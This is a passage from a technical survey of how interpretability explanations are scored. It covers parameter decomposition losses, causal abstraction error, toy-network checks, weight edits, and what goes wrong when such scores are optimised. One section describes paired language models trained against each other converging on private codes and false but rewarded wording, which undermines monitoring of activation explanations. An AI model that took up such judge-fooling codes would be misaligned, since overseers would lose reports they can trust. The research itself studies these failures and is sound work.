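Of the 38,912 subcomponents allowed, 9,972 were live. They were unevenly spread, with 3,709 in the first layer but only 848 in the second. An average of 205 were active at each position, 92 of them in the last layer. The 205 average out to between eight and nine for each of the 24 matrices, which can each have a rank of up to 768, so by this measure the decomposition is a large simplification.

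It is less accurate than the original. Its cross-entropy loss on held-out text is between 2.72 and 3.02, depending on the masks, up from 2.71. At worst, the geometric mean of the probability it gives the correct token falls from 6.7% to 4.9%.

It is hard to judge whether that is a big drop, because most of the loss comes from easy patterns that a model learns early. To help with this, the researchers report the share of training recovered, which they call "pretraining compute recovered". It is 82% with every subcomponent on, about 27% with random masks, and between 8% and 12% when only subcomponents above a cut-off stay on. The 27% figure means that, with random masks, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 27,000 of its 100,000 training steps.

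These percentages may be too high. The original model's learning rate fell gradually during training, and models usually improve as the rate falls. A model that completed a shorter training run could therefore match the masked model's loss with less than 27% of the computation. Comparisons between models are also uncertain, because a model trained for longer than was efficient has a flatter loss curve, which makes the same increase in loss look worse.

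Minimizing the loss doesn't produce the same decomposition every time. Bushnaq and colleagues compared five runs that differed only in their random starting point, matching each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the read directions, 0.48 for the write directions and 0.28 for whole subcomponents, where 1 is a perfect match. Before training, the figures were 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01. The runs therefore overlap, but many subcomponents differ. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. Alternatively, the search may stop before it reaches the best one.

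### Grouping subcomponents into mechanisms

The loss produces rank-one pieces of single matrices, but a mechanism may need several pieces from several matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues group them afterwards with a separate score based on description length:

L_group = Σᵢ sᵢ · (log₂ k + α·rᵢ)

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is how often group i is important, and rᵢ is the number of rank-one pieces in it. A group counts as important whenever any of its pieces is. Merging two pieces that are usually important together saves bits, because the description names one group instead of two. But the reader has to look at both pieces even when only one is important, and α sets how much this adds to the loss.

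If two pieces are important equally often, and the second is important in a share q of the cases in which the first is, merging them lowers the score when

α < ( q / (1 − q) ) · (log₂ k) / 2

With about 10,000 groups, two pieces merge if they overlap more than 13% of the time at α = 1, or more than 60% at α = 10. The researchers didn't tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, since most subcomponents were readable on their own. The score also compares pieces only at the same position in a text, so it can't group an attention mechanism whose pieces act on different words.

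### Setting the weights

The table shows how much each term added to the language model's total loss at the end of training. The code calculates L_imp and L_freq together, so they share a row.

| Term | Weight | Final value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_adv | 0.5 | 0.573 | 0.29 |
| L_rand | 0.5 | 0.242 | 0.12 |
| L_imp + 0.5·L_freq | 0.0002 | 1,102 | 0.22 |
| L_Δ | 10,000,000 | 0.0000024 | 24.0 |

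About 97% of the total comes from the size of the remainder. If the adversary did twice as much damage, the total would rise by just over 1%, and a slightly smaller remainder could offset that. The total is therefore almost useless for comparing two finished decompositions. It still works for training because gradient descent depends on how quickly each term changes as the parts change, so a large term that has stopped falling has little influence.

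Bushnaq and colleagues don't rank decompositions by the total loss either. They rely mainly on two of its ingredients, the divergence under a fresh adversary and the number of active parts.

The weights on the two complexity terms are also misleading. L_freq has half the weight of L_imp, but it multiplies each part's total importance, s_c, by a logarithm. In a batch of 32,768 positions, L_freq penalises a part that is important on 1% of them about four times as much as L_imp does, and a part that is important everywhere 7.5 times as much. Most of the pressure to use few parts therefore comes from L_freq. Because s_c is a total rather than an average, using the published weights with a larger batch penalises active parts more heavily.

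Bushnaq and colleagues recommend keeping the weights on L_adv and L_rand at 0.5 and adjusting the other weights. The weight on L_imp usually needs the most careful tuning. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the outputs badly, like the candidate with no parts in the small example. If it is too low, too many parts are active at once. In the 2025 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues saw both failures in a network that computes 100 simple functions. With a low weight, many parts were active on a single input, and with a high weight, the importances of needed parts fell well below 1.

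A sensible starting weight for L_freq is half that of L_imp. If the L_freq weight is too low, the method tends to find fewer subcomponents, each with several meanings. The weight on L_Δ can go up by factors of ten until the subcomponents reproduce the network almost perfectly when all are on.

This advice helps a researcher to avoid failed runs, but the choice between accuracy and brevity remains with the user.

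### When each candidate wins on one term

If one candidate is at least as good as another on every term and better on at least one, it beats the other under any positive weights, as the split by input beat the split by output. More often, one candidate is more accurate and the other is simpler, so the choice depends on the weights.

Suppose three candidates have these results on the same network:

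| Candidate | Divergence from the network | Active parts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 400 |
| B | 0.35 | 310 |
| C | 0.50 | 200 |

None of A, B and C is better than another on both measures. A weighted sum ranks A above C if it penalizes a divergence of 0.002 more than one active part, and C above A if it penalizes it less. B never ranks first, because it would beat A only if the sum penalized one part more than a divergence of about 0.0028, and it would beat C only if the sum penalized one part less than a divergence of about 0.0014. Yet B is the right choice for someone who can accept a divergence of up to 0.40 and has time to study at most 350 parts.

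A trade-off curve avoids this problem. The researcher trains decompositions with several weights on L_imp and plots each decomposition's divergence against its number of active parts. Readers can then pick a point that suits them. Bushnaq and colleagues use such plots to compare their method with transcoders. However, the curve takes many training runs, and it may have gaps because training with a weighted sum tends to miss candidates like B.

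Another option is to set a limit on one measure and minimise the other, for example by finding the fewest active parts that keep the adversarial divergence below 1. Someone still has to choose the limit, but a limit on divergence is easier to judge than a weight of 0.0002. Whoever sets the limit also has to specify the adversary.

With five terms, the full trade-off surface has too many dimensions to plot. It makes sense to treat L_Δ as a condition every candidate must meet, and to plot the adversarial divergence against the number of active parts. A table can give the random-mask divergence, the number of live parts and the readability scores for each point on the curve.

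### Measuring readability afterwards

The loss has no term for readability. Bushnaq and colleagues measured it after training, using the intruder test. They also had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro write a label of about eight words for each of the 10,000 most frequently active subcomponents. For each one, they gave the model up to 30 examples of 41 tokens, along with the tokens that most often went with the subcomponent in the text and in the network's predictions.

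There are practical reasons to leave readability out of the loss. A judge's answers don't change smoothly when a subcomponent changes slightly, so gradient descent can't use them. Scoring thousands of subcomponents with a language model at each of 400,000 steps would also be far too slow.

Leaving readability out of the loss also makes the judge's scores more informative, because training didn't reward the subcomponents for scoring well with the judge. Good scores are therefore some evidence that the other terms lead to meaningful parts, though not conclusive evidence, since even random networks can yield readable parts. The drawback is that the search ignores readability when choosing between two decompositions with equal losses. A researcher with several runs that score similarly on the other measures can still pick the most readable one.

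### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) use an alternative objective with only one term. They look for directions in which a small change to the weights would affect the network's output on some inputs but not on others.

1. Take an input x and the network's output y on another, randomly chosen input.
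2. Calculate the gradient G of the difference between the output on x and the reference y. G shows how a small change to each weight would move the output towards y or away from it.
3. Use a learned matrix V_in to express G in terms of a limited number of directions, which the researchers call subnetworks.
4. Keep only the largest coefficients in the batch, for example the top 10%, and set the rest to zero.
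5. Use a second learned matrix, V_out, to turn the remaining coefficients back into a gradient, and adjust both matrices to reduce the error.

The loss is

L = ‖ G − V_out·Λ·V_in·G ‖ / ‖ G ‖

where Λ keeps the largest coefficients and removes the others. The researcher doesn't have to balance several terms, but does have to choose the number of subnetworks, their rank and the share of coefficients to keep. The last choice brings back the problem with k that the stochastic method was designed to remove.

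The two approaches can disagree even on the two-by-two matrix. With squared distance, the gradient is 2·(Wx − y)·xᵀ. On the input [1, 0], the output is (1, 1) and the reference is (1, −1), so only the bottom-left weight has a non-zero gradient. On [0, 1], only the bottom-right weight does. The method would find one direction for each input, like the split by input, but both directions would leave out the top row of W, because the first output is 1 on both inputs and never differs from the reference. Resampling misses constant parts for the same reason. Leaving out the top row would violate the four properties, because the parts have to add up to W and the first output would fall to zero without that row.

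Chrisman and colleagues considered two other references, a uniform output and the average output. They chose the output for a random input because an average can mix values that never occur together. In early trials, all three gave reasonable results on small networks.

The method also assumes that the effects of small changes predict those of large ones. Chrisman and colleagues argue that this often holds in current models, and cite successful interventions based on gradients. The 2025 paper on the stochastic method, which has two of the same authors, calls gradient attributions poor estimates of causal importance. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the usefulness of gradients depends on the size of the change. A researcher who plans to adjust a model's weights slightly may learn more from gradients than from removal tests, but one who plans to remove a part needs to test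 its removal.

In a network that compresses five features into two dimensions, the method recovered the five encoding directions almost perfectly, and moving the weights far enough along one direction could switch off the matching feature. But the gradient error was still 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between features that are active at the same time. Someone who knew only the loss might have rejected this decomposition despite its accurate directions.

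## Checking the score on networks whose workings are known

Chrisman and colleagues could tell that their directions were accurate, despite a gradient error of 19%, only because they already knew how the small network worked. Researchers can also use known systems to check a score. If a score ranks false explanations above true ones for a system that people fully understand, there is little reason to trust it on one that nobody understands. Méloux and colleagues recall a precedent from 2017, when Jonas and Kording applied neuroscience's standard tools to a microprocessor in which they could observe everything, but failed to recover its high-level organisation.

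The check has four steps.

1. Choose a system with a known mechanism, and write down the true explanation and its alignment map.
2. Write several false explanations, from badly wrong to almost right. Some should give the correct output on every ordinary input.
3. Score all of them on the same kinds of intervention, and repeat with fresh samples.
4. Count how often the true explanation gets the better score.

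If Lᵢ is the loss of the true explanation in run i, and Mⱼ is the loss of a false one in run j, the share of pairs in the right order is

A = (1/n²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ( 1[ Lᵢ < Mⱼ ] + ½ · 1[ Lᵢ = Mⱼ ] )

where n is the number of runs for each. A score that ignores the difference gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1. (Statisticians call this quantity the AUROC.) It should be calculated separately for each false explanation. A score that always spots nine crude fakes and always falls for a subtle one would average 0.9, although the subtle one is the kind that a researcher is likely to propose.

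### Ten simulated systems

Méloux and colleagues ran the largest check of this sort. They took ten systems with agreed explanations, only one of which is a neural network, and wrote the alignment maps by hand. They made the false cases by changing the explanation, the map or the system.

| System | True explanation | Examples of false cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gas of 128 particles | Ideal gas law or Van der Waals equation | Wrong exponent on temperature; gas too dense or too cold |
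| Individual predators and prey | Lotka–Volterra population equations | Prey reproduce 1.5 times too fast; animals die of old age |
| 1,000 diffusing particles | Heat equation in one dimension | No diffusion |
| Vibrating 16 × 16 lattice | Heat equation in two dimensions | Diffusion ten times too fast |
| Simulated magnet | Ising model of neighbouring spins | Coupling twice as strong |
| Small transformer | Program that ranks three numbers | Ranks reversed |
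| Gene network in a fly embryo | A signal in one cell switches on a gene in its neighbours | Rule reversed; wrong cells |
| Wires of a two-bit adder | Addition with carries | Inverted carry, corrected by a later step |
| Transistors of a half-adder | Two logic gates | Wrong gate for the sum |
| MOS 6502 processor | Its logic gates or its instruction set | One bit of a register stuck at 0 |

The tests covered more than thirty metrics from four families. Observational metrics compare outputs on ordinary inputs. Functional metrics compare how outputs respond when the inputs change. Information-theoretic metrics measure what the internal states encode, for example with probes. Causal metrics measure the effects of interventions inside the system.

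The researchers' own entry is the causal abstraction error (CAE):

CAE = average over interventions of D( H after the intervention, κ( N after the matching intervention ) )

H is the explanation, N is the system, κ translates the system's state into the explanation's terms, and D measures how far apart the results are. IIA copies a value from another run and checks only the output. CAE can set one or several variables to any values in their ranges and check intermediate variables as well as the output. It also disturbs the parts that the explanation leaves out, using the dummy variable described earlier. Sampling can start by choosing values in the explanation and finding a matching state of the system, or by choosing a state of the system and translating it.

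A metric passed if it gave true explanations an error of at most 0.10 and false ones at least 0.15. The researchers chose these thresholds after seeing the scores, so the pass rates are probably somewhat inflated. CAE and its close relatives had the highest AUROC and worked on the widest range of systems. But the published AUROC pools all ten systems, so it includes comparisons between explanations of different systems, such as a true explanation of a gas and a false one of a processor. Someone choosing between two explanations of the same network needs the AUROC for that network alone.

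Many of the other metrics failed for reasons other than how they scored false explanations. Time-series metrics applied only to systems that change over time, and two metrics that measure sensitivity to an explanation's parameters gave no result on most systems. Several others, including the information bottleneck (which trades compression against relevance) and Sobol indices (which divide the output's variance among the inputs), gave high errors to true explanations. The researchers caution that they had too few samples to estimate the Sobol indices properly on several systems, so the Sobol result is weak evidence.

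### Six faults that ordinary outputs don't reveal

Méloux and colleagues then built six small cases in which the false explanation matches ordinary outputs or fails only under particular interventions. They ran each metric 100 times on the true and the false version, and counted the metric as detecting the fault if the two sets of scores differed significantly. They also ran CAE without its omission test, which disturbs the parts left out.

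| Fault | How the system works | False explanation | IIA | CAE without omission test | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden resource | A resource scales the final number of prey | The resource has no effect | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Backup path | y = m or (a xor b) | y = m | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Wrong middle step | m = 2x, z = m + 3 | m = 3x, z = ⅔m + 3 | Missed | Found | Found |
| False mediator | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | Found | Found | Found |
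| State that never occurs | m is always 0 or 2; the output is "true" from 2 up | The output is "true" from 1 up | Found | Found | Found |
| Missing link | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | Missed | Found | Found |

None of the observational, functional or information-theoretic metrics found the faults consistently, which was almost guaranteed because the researchers designed the faults to be invisible without the right intervention. The researchers also designed CAE, so its perfect record needs confirming on cases written by someone else. They suggest blind evaluations for future versions.

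The explanation with the wrong middle step shows how IIA can miss a fault. Suppose the base has x = 1 and the source has x = 3. In the system, the swap sets m to 6, so z is 9. In the explanation, the swap sets m to 9, so z is ⅔·9 + 3, which is also 9. The explanation's errors in computing m and in using it cancel on every swap. CAE detects the fault because it sets m to the same number in both. With m = 6, the system gives 9 and the explanation gives 7.

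Whether this counts as a fault depends on the alignment map. If the map multiplied the system's m by 1.5, the "false" explanation would be exactly right. The hand-written map rules out that rescaling here, but a map learned by gradient descent could easily include it. CAE alone doesn't rule out maps complicated enough to make a false explanation pass. Méloux and colleagues say that three features of their approach reduce this risk without removing it: each part of the system can carry only one variable, the test disturbs the parts left out, and it intervenes on several variables at once.

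The five-step swapping procedure described earlier gives different results from the study for two of the faults. With the missing link, swapping m from x = 3 into x = 1 changes the system's output to 11, while the explanation still predicts 5, so IIA should find the fault. With the state that never occurs, swaps can copy only 0 or 2, and both cut-offs give the same results for those values, so IIA should miss the fault. The study adds noise to the variables and may choose its swaps differently, which could explain the discrepancy. Its IIA results are therefore a poor guide to other implementations.

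The evidence for the omission test comes mainly from the hidden resource and the backup path. The explanation left out variables that the test could disturb in at most two of the ten larger systems. For the state that never occurs, however, disturbing the omitted variables sometimes pushed the system into that state even when the explanation was true. This raised the true explanation's error, so CAE needed more samples to distinguish it from the false one.

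### Near misses and rare mistakes

A useful score should also rise gradually as an explanation gets worse. Méloux and colleagues tested this by changing the exponent on temperature in the ideal gas law. The error was close to zero at the correct exponent of 1, and grew steadily to about 0.7 at an exponent of 0.5 and 0.42 at 1.5.

Two good explanations were harder to rank. The Van der Waals equation corrects the ideal gas law for the size of particles and the attraction between them, so it ought to be more accurate. In a thin gas, the errors were:

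| Quantity predicted | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 0.023 | 0.014 |
| Volume | 0.040 | 0.052 |
| Temperature | 0.028 | 0.044 |

The more refined Van der Waals equation did worse on two of the three. Each figure comes from only ten samples, and both equations are nearly right in a thin gas, so the differences may be noise. In denser gas, the Van der Waals equation did better, as expected, and its error stayed below 0.05 up to higher densities than the other equation's. Small differences in score mean little, which a test on crude fakes would not have shown.

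The number of interventions matters most when an explanation is wrong only on rare inputs. About 30 were enough to expose most of the false cases. To see how the number needed grows as errors become rarer, the researchers used Tracr, which compiles short programs into the weights of a transformer. Their program ranked the numbers in a list, and the false explanation gave the first number the highest rank whenever it was the lowest, which happens with probability 1/ℓ in a list of length ℓ. For lists of up to 15 numbers, finding the error 95% of the time took roughly 2.5 interventions per item in the list. By the same logic, it would take about 3,000 random interventions to have a 95% chance of finding an error that affects one input in a thousand.

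### Recovering the parts of toy networks

Parameter decomposition usually gets a different check. Researchers run the whole search on a small trained network and see whether it finds the known parts. In their 2025 tests of the stochastic method, Bushnaq and colleagues used networks that squeeze a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it:

x̂ = ReLU( WᵀWx + b )

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature uses one column of W, so the true parts are the columns. The researchers compared them with the subcomponents by

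match = (1/m) · Σⱼ max over c of cos( column j of U_cV_cᵀ, column j of W )

where m is the number of features. They also divided the length of each matching column by the length of the true one. The ideal value of both measures is 1.

| Network | Match | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an extra copying step | 1.000 | 0.992 |
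| 40 in 10, with an extra copying step | 1.000 | 1.031 |

The match measures whether each true part has a counterpart and ignores surplus parts, so five correct columns plus a hundred spurious ones would also score 1.000. The researchers checked for surplus parts separately in the smallest network. They allowed 20 subcomponents, and the 15 that matched no column had almost no weight. The copying step also tested for surplus parts, because a method prone to feature splitting could have divided it into many narrow pieces. In two dimensions, this step needs exactly two rank-one pieces, and the method produced two. The older attribution-based method failed on the networks with this step.

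A harder network uses 50 neurons to compute 100 functions of the form xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). The method split the neurons' input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one for each function. It split the output matrix into 50 subcomponents that were all needed together, which the researchers interpret as a single mechanism of rank 50. The older method had found about 100 separate parts in the output matrix.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they were originally unsure which answer was right for the output matrix. They now favour the new method's answer because it reproduces the network's computations more cleanly, and they blame the older result on a bad choice of k. These reasons are sensible, but the output matrix can't serve as an independent test if the decomposition helped determine what its true parts were. The input matrix is better evidence because the researchers had a prediction for it.

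They also spread the computation over two and three layers and found subcomponents for each function in all the input matrices. With two layers, the subcomponents' contributions were slightly but consistently too large. The researchers don't know why, though they suspect poorly chosen settings.

Trying to recover a known decomposition tests the loss and the search together. A failure could mean that the loss scores a false decomposition better than the true one, or that gradient descent got stuck before reaching the true one. Starting the search at the true decomposition shows which happened. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this with a sparse autoencoder that was allowed too few active parts, training moved away from the true decomposition, so the loss was at fault.

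### Whether planted mechanisms resemble learned ones

Compiled transformers are convenient because the program is the true explanation. But a compiler can give every variable its own place, and nothing in training pushes a network to do the same. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed in 2026, the two subcomponents behind attention to the previous token have substantial weight in several attention heads, even though one head in the second layer puts about 60% of its attention on that token and so looks like the part responsible. Removing the interaction between the two subcomponents weakened attention to recent tokens in every head that had shown it. Jobs also overlap, since two different pairs of subcomponents in the same layer detect phrases like "it is".

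InterpBench (2024) uses interchange interventions to train small transformers to follow chosen circuits, and also trains the parts outside each circuit to have no effect on the output. This produces networks with known mechanisms and weights more like those of ordinary networks. However, the training rewards the same agreement that IIA measures, so a high IIA for the true circuit is expected. The networks are more useful for testing whether a score rejects false circuits, and for testing scores that played no part in the training.

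The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, from 2025, mostly uses ordinary language models rather than networks whose workings are known. One track compares methods for finding circuits, and another compares methods for locating a given variable. In the original results, methods based on attribution or learned masks did best at finding circuits. DAS did best at locating variables, while SAE features were no better than neurons. These rankings rely on causal scores being sound, so they can't be used to test whether the scores are sound.

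Failure on a planted mechanism is more informative than success. A score that prefers a reversed ranking program to the real one is wrong, because the real program is known. Passing shows only that the score works on a mechanism with clean variables and little redundancy, and learned mechanisms may have messier variables and more redundancy. Toy networks that learn their own weights are a more realistic test, since they can store features in superposition, but researchers can be sure of the right answer only while the networks stay simple.

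### Judging a decomposition by its use

Nobody has the true explanation of an ordinary language model, so the alternative is to test what a decomposition helps people do. Bushnaq and colleagues decompose weights partly for practical goals, such as making precise edits with predictable effects. In a first attempt, they edited a model to favour surprised faces when it wrote emoticons. Adapters, which are small trained additions to the weights, caused fewer side effects than this edit, except in unrelated text when the adapters had only ten training examples.

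A researcher at Goodfire later tried a harder task on the same model, destroying its ability to predict German while preserving its English. Instead of rewriting subcomponents, he used gradient descent to change their strength, starting with 16 related to German. With few German training tokens, this method damaged English less than adapters did, but as the number of tokens grew, the adapters matched it and then did better.

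Most of the 16 labels described foreign text in general, and only one mentioned German alone. Training only the strength of the subcomponent with that label worked better. The table gives the number of German tokens each method needed to reduce German predictions to chance while raising the loss on English by less than 0.1.

| What training could change | Trained numbers | German tokens needed | Effect on other languages |
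|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of one subcomponent | 1 | 4 | Damaged Italian, but hardly affected French or Spanish |
| Rank-one adapters on all 24 matrices | About 55,000 | 32 | Often ruined French, Spanish and Italian |
| Rank-four adapters on all 24 matrices | About 221,000 | 32 | Less damage, but still considerable |
| Rank-one adapter on the subcomponent's own matrix | About 1,500 | Between 4 and 32 | Large damage to all three |

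The best solution reversed the subcomponent's sign. The last row rules out the simple explanation that the edit worked only because it was confined to the right matrix.

The comparison of token counts favors the edit, as the researcher points out. The decomposition had already used a large amount of text, some of it German, and the labeling had used examples of when each subcomponent mattered. The experiment also didn't test an edit based on an SAE, so it doesn't show that parameter decomposition is better for this purpose than other decompositions.

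The effects on French and Spanish are more interesting because the researcher had mistakenly set the training procedure to protect only English. Nothing in the training goal required the adapters to spare other languages, but the label "German" implied that this edit would. The label therefore correctly predicted an effect outside the training goal, as well as helping to reach that goal.

The main argument for judging decompositions by use is that the test works on real models, needs no agreed list of true parts, and compares the decomposition with tools that people would otherwise choose. Users also don't have to choose weights in a loss function, since they can measure the result they care about.

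An edit can succeed even when the account behind it is partial or mistaken. In the German experiment, the edit met its target but damaged Italian. That damage prompted a check of the texts that activate the subcomponent, which indicated that it wasn't purely German, so its label was wrong. Similarly, the six-part graph for "her" predicts the right word but fails against an adversary. An adapter explains nothing about the network, but with enough examples it produced a cleaner emoticon edit than the decomposition did, so a score based only on task success would have ranked the adapter first.

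Measuring side effects on a wide range of text makes the test harder to pass by luck. The damage to Italian exposed the wrong label, which a test on German and English alone would have missed. Before making an edit, whoever proposes a decomposition can list which behaviours should change and which should stay the same, and someone else can then choose the texts to check both lists. An adapter can still have smaller side effects, but it comes with no such predictions to check.

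## What goes wrong when the score is optimised directly

A score that ranks finished explanations correctly can mislead when used as a training target, because training may raise the score without improving the explanation. What goes wrong depends on what the training changes. A search that adjusts the decomposition can fit it to one test at the expense of others. Training the model that writes the labels can produce wording that a model judge understands and people don't. Training the network itself can make an explanation true, but of the changed network rather than the original.

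### Decompositions that fit one test

The parameter decomposition lost its clear lead over transcoders once Bushnaq and colleagues trained both on the network's final output, using the same KL divergence. For this comparison, they had to decide what each transcoder should receive as input, and they tried three conditions:

- Clean inputs: every transcoder receives the activations that the original network would have produced.
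- Errors passed on: every transcoder receives whatever the replaced layers before it produced, including their mistakes.
- One layer at a time: the researchers replace a single MLP layer and leave the others alone.

A transcoder that copied its layer exactly would do equally well in all three. The table gives the increase in the language model's loss from its value of 2.71 before any replacement.

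| Condition in training | Same condition in testing | Different condition in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 0.18 at best | About 2.9 to 3.5 with errors passed on |
| Errors passed on | 0.32 at best | About 1.6 to 2.2 with clean inputs |
| One layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four layers replaced |

An increase of 0.18 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a sixth, while an increase of 3.5 divides it by 33. Cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several later layers, showed the same pattern.

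A transcoder can do well when its input comes from an earlier transcoder and badly when its input comes from the original layer. Suppose the first layer should output 10 and the second should double it to 20, but the first layer's replacement outputs only 8. If the second replacement is trained on that output, it can learn to multiply by 2.5, and the final output is still 20. Given the correct input of 10, it would output 25. A score based on the final output would be perfect when the two replacements run together, although neither does what its layer does.

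The parameter decomposition increased the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in all three conditions. On clean inputs, transcoders with 16 active latents increased it by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the decomposition, but the decomposition transferred much better. Bushnaq and colleagues see its worse results in matched conditions as an expected consequence of faithfulness, because a method that learns to compensate for one pattern of errors will beat one that doesn't.

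They give two reasons for the stability. The subcomponents are pieces of the original weights, so they don't have to approximate a layer using a different kind of function. Training also masks random groups of matrices, which covers situations similar to all three conditions. The second reason weakens the comparison, since each set of transcoders was trained on only one condition. Transcoders trained on a random mixture of the three would be a fairer test. A long adversarial search also still ruins the decomposition's output.

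Readability can also conflict with the causal terms. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) removed two terms from a version of the same method: the one that tests ablations and the one that makes the parts add up to the weights. On two language models, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8b, the parts became more interpretable but slightly less diverse. A search that weighted readability heavily might therefore sacrifice the terms that tie the parts to the network. The paper questions whether those terms are worth having, because they may bring no benefit beyond making the weights easier to edit. But anyone who wants to know what the network computes needs some term that ties the parts to the network.

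### Labels that only the judge understands

Suppose a language model writes labels for parts of a network and is rewarded when a judge can use them to sort active passages from silent ones. The model can increase its reward by describing a part better, but also by exploiting quirks in the judge. For example, the judge might mark every passage containing a place name as active whenever a label includes the word "notable". The label "notable things" would then score well for a part that responds to cities, even though a person reading it couldn't tell what the part does.

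The problem gets worse if the judge is trained too, because the two models can then converge on a code. Suppose the writer describes activations from texts about cooking, law and chess, using one word for each topic, and the judge has to recover the activation from the word. The three words can be assigned to the three topics in six ways, and each allows perfect recovery as long as both models use the same assignment. Only one of the six is correct, and in two of them every description is false.

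The reward does not favour the true assignment. The problem can arise without either model intending to deceive, and the words can look like ordinary English. Testing on new texts wouldn't reveal it either, since the code works just as well on them.

### Explanations trained by reconstruction

This risk became practical in 2026 with natural language autoencoders (NLAs). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together by reinforcement learning. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a text description. The other, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) writes the loss as

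L = average over h and z of ‖ h − AR(z) ‖²

where h is the activation, z is the verbaliser's description of it and AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − Σ ‖ h − AR(z) ‖² / Σ ‖ h − h̄ ‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstructor that always returns the average scores 0.

The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The readability comes partly from how training starts. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), training was unstable when both models began as exact copies of the network under study. The developers therefore first trained each model on activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text. In the example with three topics, this would start both models near the true assignment, but the reward doesn't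 keep them there.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the explanations grew more informative during training. But the explanations also make verifiably false claims about the input, and *From Correlation to Cause* notes that the rate of such claims doesn't fall with training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that, as training went on, the explanations became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details and writing defects. The two findings differ on whether the problem grows, but both show that a better reconstruction score doesn't mean more truthful text.

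*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) helps to explain why. For each of 40 conversations, the study compared the true account of an activation with eight accounts of other activations. A model that scores accounts by how well they reconstruct the activation gave the true one a higher score in all 320 comparisons. When choosing among all 40 activations, it picked the right one 95% of the time, where chance is 2.5%. But this kind of score could not reliably distinguish a true account from a fluent alternative in which one claim had been made false. An account scores well when its details help distinguish the activation from others, and false details can do that as well as true ones.

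The clearest evidence of private codes comes from an artificial setting in which the researchers knew which claims were true. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), verbalisers and reconstructors trained together consistently came to use false wording that the reconstruction depended on. The share of claims the reconstruction relied on exceeded the share that were true by 0.30 to 0.80, and two natural changes to the training didn't fix this. The result shows that codes are possible under the objective and that ordinary training produces them, but not how common they are in NLAs for real language models, which start from readable summaries.

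A separate worry is that the verbaliser barely uses the activation. An activation contains a lot of information about nearby words, so a model could learn to rewrite the text and add a plausible guess. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this text inversion. It uses models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. Verbalisers that had not been trained on these models named the secret word in their explanations at 14% to 27% of positions. They could not have copied the word, since it isn't in the text, but they could have guessed it from the hints. A good control would be to ask a language model to name the word from the text alone.

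*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests explanations on tasks that an auditor might have. The explanations should reveal knowledge that the model doesn't state, whether a hint misled it, and whether it silently made something up. Every measure improved early in training, but extended training could hurt performance on some of the auditing tests, and reconstruction error alone would not have revealed this.

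Lek and colleagues changed the reward instead. Their method, Flow-NLA, models the whole distribution of activations that fit an explanation. An ordinary reconstructor returns a single activation, which hides some differences between explanations. Suppose one explanation is compatible with the values −1 and 1, equally often, and another with a bell curve that has the same mean and variance. The best single guess for both is 0, with an expected squared error of 1, so the ordinary reward can't distinguish them. On three families of models, Flow-NLA kept the gains in usefulness while slowing the growth of unsupported claims and writing defects, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining claims are true.

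A user can also test for a private code by having an unrelated model reword each explanation. If the ordinary meaning carries the information, reconstruction should still work. A reconstructor trained with another verbaliser provides a similar check. Neither check is conclusive, because two verbalisers that both learned from Claude's summaries may have picked up the same false habits. The explanations' claims still need checking against the input or interventions on the network.

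### Training the network to match an explanation

Interchange intervention training starts with an explanation and changes the network until the explanation fits. Geiger and colleagues use the loss

L(θ) = Σ_b Σ_s Loss( H(b; V ← V(s)), N_θ(b; Π(V) ← Π(V)(s)) )

where θ stands for the network's weights and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the formula for IIA. After each swap, gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the network's output moves towards the explanation's. The weights that come before the swap receive two updates, one through the run on the base and one through the run on the source. If the loss reaches zero, the explanation is an exact causal abstraction of the network for that variable.

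In the two-neuron network with an IIA of 81.25%, the swap from [1, 0] into [0, 1] should have given "true", but the output was −0.05. One step of training on this swap raised the weight connecting the first input to H₁ from 0.45 to 0.5012, and the weight connecting the second input to H₂ from 0.50 to 0.5512. It also raised the final layer's weights slightly and changed the constant from −1 to −0.9488. The output for the swap is now 0.13, and all 32 swaps give the predicted answer. Each neuron still has the small leakage of 0.05, but the answers no longer depend on it.

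Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a puzzle of four handwritten digit images. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The researchers held certain combinations out of the training set for testing. They aligned each digit's value with the part of an early layer that lies above its image.

| Training | Correct on new combinations | IIA on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
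| Ordinary | 0.00% | 20.60% |
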